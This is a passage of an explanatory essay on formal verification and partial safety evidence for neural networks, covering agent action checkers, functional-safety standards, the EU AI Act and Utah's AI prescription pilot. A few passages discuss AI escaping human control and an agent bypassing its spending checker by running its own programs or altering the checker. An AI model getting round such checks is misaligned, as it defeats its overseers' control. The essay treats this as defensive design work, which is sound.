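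The evidence about specifications is more mixed, since language models often get them wrong even for conventional software. The defenders want AI to suggest changes and find surprising consequences, while people keep control of the final text. That would help experts notice omissions but would not settle disagreements about what counts as harm.

Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a safety proof applies to the system that is answering. The defenders propose cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering. These would help close the implementation gap between the verified system and the deployed one, but users would then have to trust the hardware.

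**Formal guarantees may not cover the greatest dangers.** Dickson doubts that methods that can't guarantee a truthful chatbot will protect people from an AI that escapes human control. The reply concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots "seems intractable", because ordinary language covers so many subjects. It recommends formal specification for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Securing these would also limit the damage that a hostile person or AI could do.

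Both sides therefore agree that nobody can currently prove that a general chatbot will never help anyone cause harm, but they disagree about how much protection many narrow guarantees would together provide. Hatfield-Dodds supports developing verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. He expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, and notes that a simple loop can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out.

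### How far a criterion can be written down

Whether formal verification can help depends partly on how precisely anyone can state the criterion:

| Can people write it down? | Example | What a verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in a form that a program can check | An agent never spends more than $500 a day | Try to prove it or find a counterexample |
| Yes, but only in words or in mathematics that no program can apply | An assistant serves its user's preferences and learns them from the user's behaviour | Nothing, until someone finds a version that a program can check |
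| No | No answer ever contributes to harm anywhere | Nothing |

A criterion can move up the table if it becomes easier to specify formally. Researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues think it may eventually be feasible to write some broad safety rules by hand. Criteria may also move out of the bottom row if people agree on what counts as harm in one setting, such as a hospital or a bank.

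Some dangers would remain even if every system met its specification. For example, people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose the ability to supervise it. No single decision would break a rule, so a better verifier would not detect the problem.

### Rules for an agent's actions

The most practical targets are rules about specific actions, which don't require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

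The same approach suits an AI agent that acts through a tool interface, a fixed set of commands such as "send a message" or "make a payment". A small conventional program can check each command before carrying it out. The language model can be any size, because the guarantee depends on the checking program. Conventional verification can handle programs of this kind, and researchers have already used it to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

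Suppose an agent may spend up to $500 a day. A limit on each payment isn't enough, because the agent could make a hundred payments of $500. The checking program has to keep a running total. If s is the amount spent so far today and a is the next payment, the rule is:

s + a ≤ 500.

The total starts at zero and grows only through payments that satisfy the rule, so it can never exceed $500. The vancomycin controller's property worked the same way, with the drug already in the blood in place of the money already spent.

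This guarantee assumes that the agent has no other way to spend money. If it can write and run its own programs, one of them might contact a bank directly. The team therefore has to block every other route and keep the agent from changing the checking program or its running total.

Each rule also leaves part of the original hazard uncovered:

| Hazard | Rule that a program can check | What the rule misses |
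|---|---|---|
| The agent wastes money | Daily spending stays within $500 | Useless purchases below the limit |
| The agent leaks customer records | No attachment leaves the company without a person's approval | Records that the agent copies into the text of a message |
| The agent destroys data | The agent can't delete files outside its own folder | Files that it overwrites with wrong information |
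| The chatbot claims to be human | When the filter detects a question about identity, the chatbot gives a fixed reply | Questions that the filter doesn't recognise |
| The chatbot gives dangerous instructions | Answers contain none of the listed terms | The same instructions in other words |

The third column shows where to add further rules. For example, removing the agent's permission to write outside its folder would prevent it from overwriting other files. But for the hazard in the last row, any list of terms will miss some wordings, so a team has to rely on trained classifiers, attempts to break the system and human review, none of which proves that the chatbot is safe.

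## Deciding whether "mostly safe" is enough

Most networks in use have no safety proof, and many, such as film recommenders, don't need one because their failures do little harm. A network that sets drug doses could kill a patient by getting one wrong. Whether partial evidence of safety is enough therefore depends on what a failure can do and on how people use the system.

### A procedure in five steps

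1. **Name the worst credible harm.** This is the worst result that could plausibly follow from a wrong output, given the rest of the system. A spam filter's typical mistake is an advert in the inbox, but its worst is probably a hidden message from a hospital.
2. **Count the uses.** Decide how many such failures a year would be tolerable, and divide by the number of uses a year. The result is the highest acceptable failure rate.
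3. **Ask who chooses the inputs.** A failure probability means little if someone gains from finding the inputs that fail.
4. **Ask whether anyone can catch an error in time and undo it.**
5. **Match the type of guarantee to the answers.**

A company might use a network to read the amounts on its invoices so that a program can pay them. The worst credible harm is a payment ten times too large. The company handles 30,000 invoices a year and can tolerate one such error a year, so the limit is 1 in 30,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take about 90,000 tests without a failure. Even then, a dishonest supplier could look for a layout that the network misreads.

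The company can add a conventional program that compares each amount with the purchase order and holds the payment if they differ. If this check catches 99% of the errors, the company can accept a network that misreads 1 invoice in 300, and 900 error-free tests are enough. The company also has to test the check, for example by planting 300 wrong amounts and confirming that it stops them all. The check works against dishonest suppliers too, as long as they can't alter the purchase orders.

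| Situation | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| A failure can kill or seriously injure, and nothing else would prevent the harm | A proof of a property derived from the hazard, plus tests of its assumptions |
| A failure can kill or seriously injure, but a simple backup can take over in time | A proof for the backup and the switch to it, and a measured failure rate for the network |
| The harm is moderate, and someone may choose inputs to cause it | A proof of a narrow rule or a check on each output, plus a deliberate search for failures |
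| The harm is moderate, and nobody is trying to cause it | A statistical guarantee at the rate from step 2, plus monitoring for changes in the inputs |
| The harm is small and easy to undo | Ordinary testing and a way to report errors |

One system can have requirements that belong in different rows. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues contrast a functional requirement, that a temperature should settle around 30°C, with a safety requirement, that it must never exceed 60°C. Meeting the first requirement most of the time may be good enough, but the second needs a proof or an independent cut-off.

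Sometimes the table requires a proof that nobody can produce. The team can then reduce the possible harm, add a backup or restrict the inputs until weaker evidence is enough. If none of these works, the team should not deploy the system, because the hazard is just as large when the proof is difficult.

### Failure rates in functional safety and aviation

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment people rely on to prevent accidents, such as an emergency shut-off valve. Its general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. Each level limits failures per demand for equipment that acts only occasionally, and dangerous failures per hour for equipment in continuous use. The table also shows how much failure-free testing would support the upper end of each range with 95% confidence.

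| Level | Failures per demand | Clean tests needed | Dangerous failures in continuous use | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 per 1 million to 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 per 10 million to 1 million hours | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 per 100 million to 10 million hours | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 per 1 billion to 100 million hours | 300 million |

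Testing to the limits on failures per demand is feasible even at level 4, if the tests are realistic and independent. For continuous use, testing to the limit takes 34 years on a single machine, even at level 1.

A team can compare a network's statistical guarantee with the limits in this table. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a network's error rate on the inputs it receives in use equals the standard's probability of failure on demand, provided every error counts as a failure. However, the limits apply to the whole safety function, including sensors and valves, so the network can account for only part of the allowed failure probability.

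The standard also treats software differently from hardware. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate. For software, the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter at each level. In conventional software, these methods can support a belief that the program may have no faults, which Bensalem and colleagues call "possible perfection". They doubt that this belief can be justified for neural networks, because failures are too easy to find.

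Aviation rules for large aircraft are similar. Regulators expect each failure condition that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause one. Software has to meet levels of development rigour instead of a measured failure rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning extends this approach with "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on data, training and the finished model. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act without supervision.

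### Standards for AI and the EU's AI Act

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for neural networks. A team can use these methods to check whether the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, or to find how large a region it can prove stable. The team still has to justify its choice of threshold.

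It also requires clearly defined attributes for the inputs a network should handle. Its example for face detection includes faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. A buyer can learn from these limits where to expect the network to work, but they are not a precondition that a verifier can use.

Fink and colleagues write that ISO/IEC 24029, the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. A safety engineer first derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a specialist encodes those limits for a verifier. IEC 61511, the current standard for safety systems in the process industry, does not consider neural networks, so it provides no accepted route for using one for emergency shutdown in a chemical plant.

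The EU's AI Act has legal force, but it sets no failure rate either. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers of high-risk systems to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to control those that remain. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The law therefore accepts statistical evidence, but Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

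A separate article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the general rule that compliance with all these duties takes account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. As verification tools improve, providers may find it harder to justify relying on tests where a proof is practical.

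These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The duties were delayed partly because the European standards meant to turn them into practical steps are late.

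### Arguments for tolerating failures

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved can make it less accurate, as it did for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The same kind of training would make an app that sorts holiday photographs less accurate for all its users, to protect against image changes that nobody is making. Writing and checking a specification also takes expert time.

How much work a proof takes, and how much accuracy the model loses, depends on the property. A small conventional program can enforce a daily spending limit without affecting the accuracy of the language model behind it. Before a team rejects proofs as impractical, it should look for a narrow rule that covers the worst harm.

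Another argument is that many errors do little harm. If a music service suggests a song that the listener dislikes, the listener skips it, and preventing that error isn't worth the work of a proof. This argument is convincing when whoever decides to tolerate the errors also suffers the harm. It is less convincing for a mail provider, which loses almost nothing when its filter hides someone else's job offer. The average harm can also be low even when a rare error is severe, so the procedure starts with the worst credible harm.

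The alternatives to a network make mistakes too. If a clerk misreads 1 form in 100 and a network misreads 1 in 1,000, refusing to replace the clerk without a proof could lead to more errors while the team waits for the proof. The comparison is fair only if both handle the same forms and the team considers the severity of the errors as well as their number. For example, the clerk's mistakes might be single wrong digits that are easy to correct, while the network's might include invented names.

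### Arguments against

The number of failures grows with use. At one failure per million uses, a small clinic that uses a system 1,000 times a day would go almost three years between failures on average. A service with a billion uses a day would average 1,000 failures a day. The benefits grow with use too, and a thousand minor errors, such as skipped songs, are not a disaster. But when a failure can cause serious harm, a rate that was acceptable in a small trial may be unacceptable after a worldwide launch, even if the network hasn't changed.

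Attackers are a more fundamental problem, because a low failure rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. A provider can limit the number of attempts, hide the result or reverse the damage. These measures may be enough to protect a shop's discount codes, where an attacker gains little from each success, but they don't help if one success releases dangerous information that nobody can take back.

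Copies of the same network also share its faults. A customer whom one clerk wrongly rejects may succeed with another, but if a thousand offices use the same network, the customer gets the same wrong answer everywhere. On the other hand, one correction can fix all the copies, which is much faster than retraining a thousand clerks. The provider has to notice the fault before correcting it, so it makes sense to release new versions to a few users first and keep the old version ready.

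Finally, people may reuse a harmless network for something dangerous. Missing a few people is acceptable when a network counts shoppers for a store's statistics, but not when a warehouse robot relies on the same network to avoid people. The EU's approach depends heavily on a system's declared purpose. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance do not qualify.

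The usual reply is that responsibility should pass to whoever reuses the network. The AI Act does this for companies that change a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This is reasonable because the original developer can't foresee every use, but it works only if the new user can find out what the developer tested. The developer should therefore publish the original purpose and the limits of the evidence along with the network.

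These objections do not show that every minor system needs a full proof. Systems used at scale need a lower failure rate, and shared faults need to be found and fixed quickly. A failure rate is the wrong measure only when someone might attack the system.

### A database index that can be wrong and still give the right answer

A database index finds a record by its key, such as a customer number. Suppose a table holds a million records sorted by key. A conventional search repeatedly halves the list and needs up to 20 comparisons. A learned index uses a small model to predict the record's position, then searches only nearby.

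The model's predictions don't have to be exact, because the program can measure how wrong they are:

1. Run the finished model on each of the million stored keys.
2. Record the largest difference between a predicted and a true position, say 200.
3. For every later query, search from 200 places before the predicted position to 200 places after it.

This window contains at most 401 records, so the search takes up to 9 comparisons. The program measured the error for every stored key, which amounts to a proof that the search always finds a stored key. If the search finds nothing, the key isn't in the table.

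A badly wrong prediction slows the index but doesn't make it return wrong answers. If the model misplaces a single key by 50,000 positions, the window grows to about 100,000 records and each search takes up to 17 comparisons. Someone who can add records might choose ones that cause this slowdown. The team can limit it by switching back to the conventional search when the window becomes too large.

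The guarantee has conditions. Adding 300 records at the start of the table moves every existing record by 300 places, so the program has to widen the window or measure the errors again. Rounding can shift a prediction if the query runs on a different machine, so the window needs a small margin. Range searches need an extra check. A query for all orders since 3 May could start at a date with no orders, for which the program never measured the error. The program has to check that the records at the two ends of the window fall on either side of that date, and widen the window if they don't.

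### Spam filters and recommenders

A spam filter can miss spam or block wanted email, and estimating how often each error happens takes different evidence. Spammers choose their messages to get past the filter, so last month's rate of missed spam may not hold next month. Senders of wanted email have no reason to get themselves blocked, so random samples give a better estimate of how often the filter blocks their messages.

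Suppose the filter hides 1 wanted email in 10,000. Someone who receives 50 wanted emails a day loses one about every 200 days, which sounds tolerable. A provider that handles a billion wanted emails a day hides 100,000 of them. If it deletes them, some people will miss medical appointments or court dates. Moving them to a searchable folder makes most of the errors reversible, but doesn't help people who never open it.

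A low overall error rate can also mask a high error rate for one group. Suppose 0.1% of wanted emails are in a less common language, and the filter hides 5% of those. This adds only 0.005 percentage points to the overall error rate, but people who write in that language lose one message in 20. The provider should measure the error rate for such groups separately.

A conventional program can also guarantee some narrow rules, such as keeping a copy of every message the filter deletes for 30 days. The provider can prove that the program follows such a rule without analysing the network, and the rule protects against the worst harm better than a slightly more accurate filter would.

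For recommenders, the hard part is defining a failure. One dull video does no harm, so nobody needs a guarantee against it. But a feed might show a distressed teenager a long series of videos about self-harm, each of which would be acceptable by itself. An error rate per video doesn't measure this harm. The team needs to specify a property of the whole sequence, such as a limit on how many videos on a sensitive subject one person sees in a day. The limit is easy to enforce, but it depends on a classifier to recognise the subject.

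### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians would review the system's decisions in three stages.

The system's design limits the possible harm. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system treats only adults, doesn't treat severe acne, and chooses from preapproved topical treatments. If a conventional program enforces that list, no error in the network can lead to a prescription for a dangerous tablet. Enforcing the list proves a weaker property, like those at the lenient levels of a safety hierarchy. The worst credible remaining harm is probably a severe allergic reaction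 or harm from a cream that is unsuitable during pregnancy. Patients supply the inputs and could give false answers, but they have little to gain from the wrong cream.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages as the company announced them:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
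| 2 | Up to 500 | The system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Reports differ on how often the later reviews take place. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

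If the physicians found no errors in 100 patients, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%. With no errors in 500 patients, it would be 0.6%. But the pilot can advance with some disagreement. Five disagreements in 100 cases give an upper limit of about 10% on the disagreement rate, and 25 in 500 give about 7%. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases. The company says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations so far.

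Disagreement is also an imprecise measure of error. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals, and this rose to 97% after a second physician's review, which removed two-thirds of the apparent errors. Agreement can also make the system look more accurate than it is, because a doctor who sees its choice first may accept it too readily. Nolla could test for this by asking some doctors to choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

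The requirement of no serious adverse events is easy to meet, because acne creams rarely cause serious harm and even a system that chose badly would probably pass. In the first stage, physicians also stop any prescription they consider unsafe, so the patients' outcomes depend on the physicians' judgement as well as the system's.

The last stage has the least protection against rare errors. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and one each month is unsuitable but causes no reported side effect. The sample has a 10% chance of including it. Over nine months, reviewers have about a 40% chance of never seeing such a case.

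For mild acne this may be acceptable, because patients can stop using a cream and can message a physician at any time. The same results would not justify adding isotretinoin, an acne tablet that can cause severe birth defects. The worst harm would then be irreversible, and an upper limit of 0.6% would allow six such errors in every 1,000 prescriptions.

Officials and doctors in Utah have already disagreed about who should make such judgements. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, a law firm's article, reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the suspension of the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill met the standard of care. The state's AI office refused, finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" (Hooper Lundy, 2026). More data might narrow this disagreement,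 but the state still has to decide whose judgement counts. It would help to settle both that and the threshold before a pilot starts.

### Wording a claim of partial safety

A claim should let readers work out what the evidence covers without having to study the proof or test. For the vancomycin controller, a fair summary might be:

In a simplified model of the body, this version of the controller never raises the drug's concentration above the limit. The proof assumes accurate blood tests, a patient of at least 50 kg with none of the drug in the blood at the start, and doses far enough apart for each to reach its peak. It does not show that the doses cure the infection.

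This is longer than "provably safe", but a doctor can tell from it which patients the proof leaves out. Similar changes improve other common claims:

| Misleading claim | Better wording |
|---|---|
| "The classifier is 66% robust." | "The classifier labels 66% of the test images correctly, with a proof that changes of up to two brightness levels cannot alter those labels. The other 34% have a wrong label, a counterexample or no result." |
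| "The system is 99.9% safe." | "We found no failures in 3,000 independent tests on inputs drawn from last year's records. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of similar inputs fail. An attacker may be able to find one." |
| "The filter loses only one email in a million." | "The filter hides about 1,000 wanted emails a day." (For a service that delivers a billion.) |
| "The verifier found no problems." | "The verifier ran out of time on 12 of the 50 properties, so we don't know whether they hold." |
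| "The state has approved the system as safe." | "The state has waived certain rules for a 12-month pilot." |

The last correction matches the terms in Utah. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes the permission as relief from certain rules, not as an endorsement. The company may publish factual statements, but its advertising must not imply that the state endorses the product. Its terms of service also can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. The liability condition gives the company a reason not to promise more than its evidence supports.

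The state's permission also doesn't settle whether the system complies with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review, which a state cannot waive. "Authorised in Utah" is therefore more accurate than "fully approved".

The provider should also give the network's version and the test date with any failure rate, and should withdraw the safety claim after retraining the network or when monitoring shows that the inputs have drifted.
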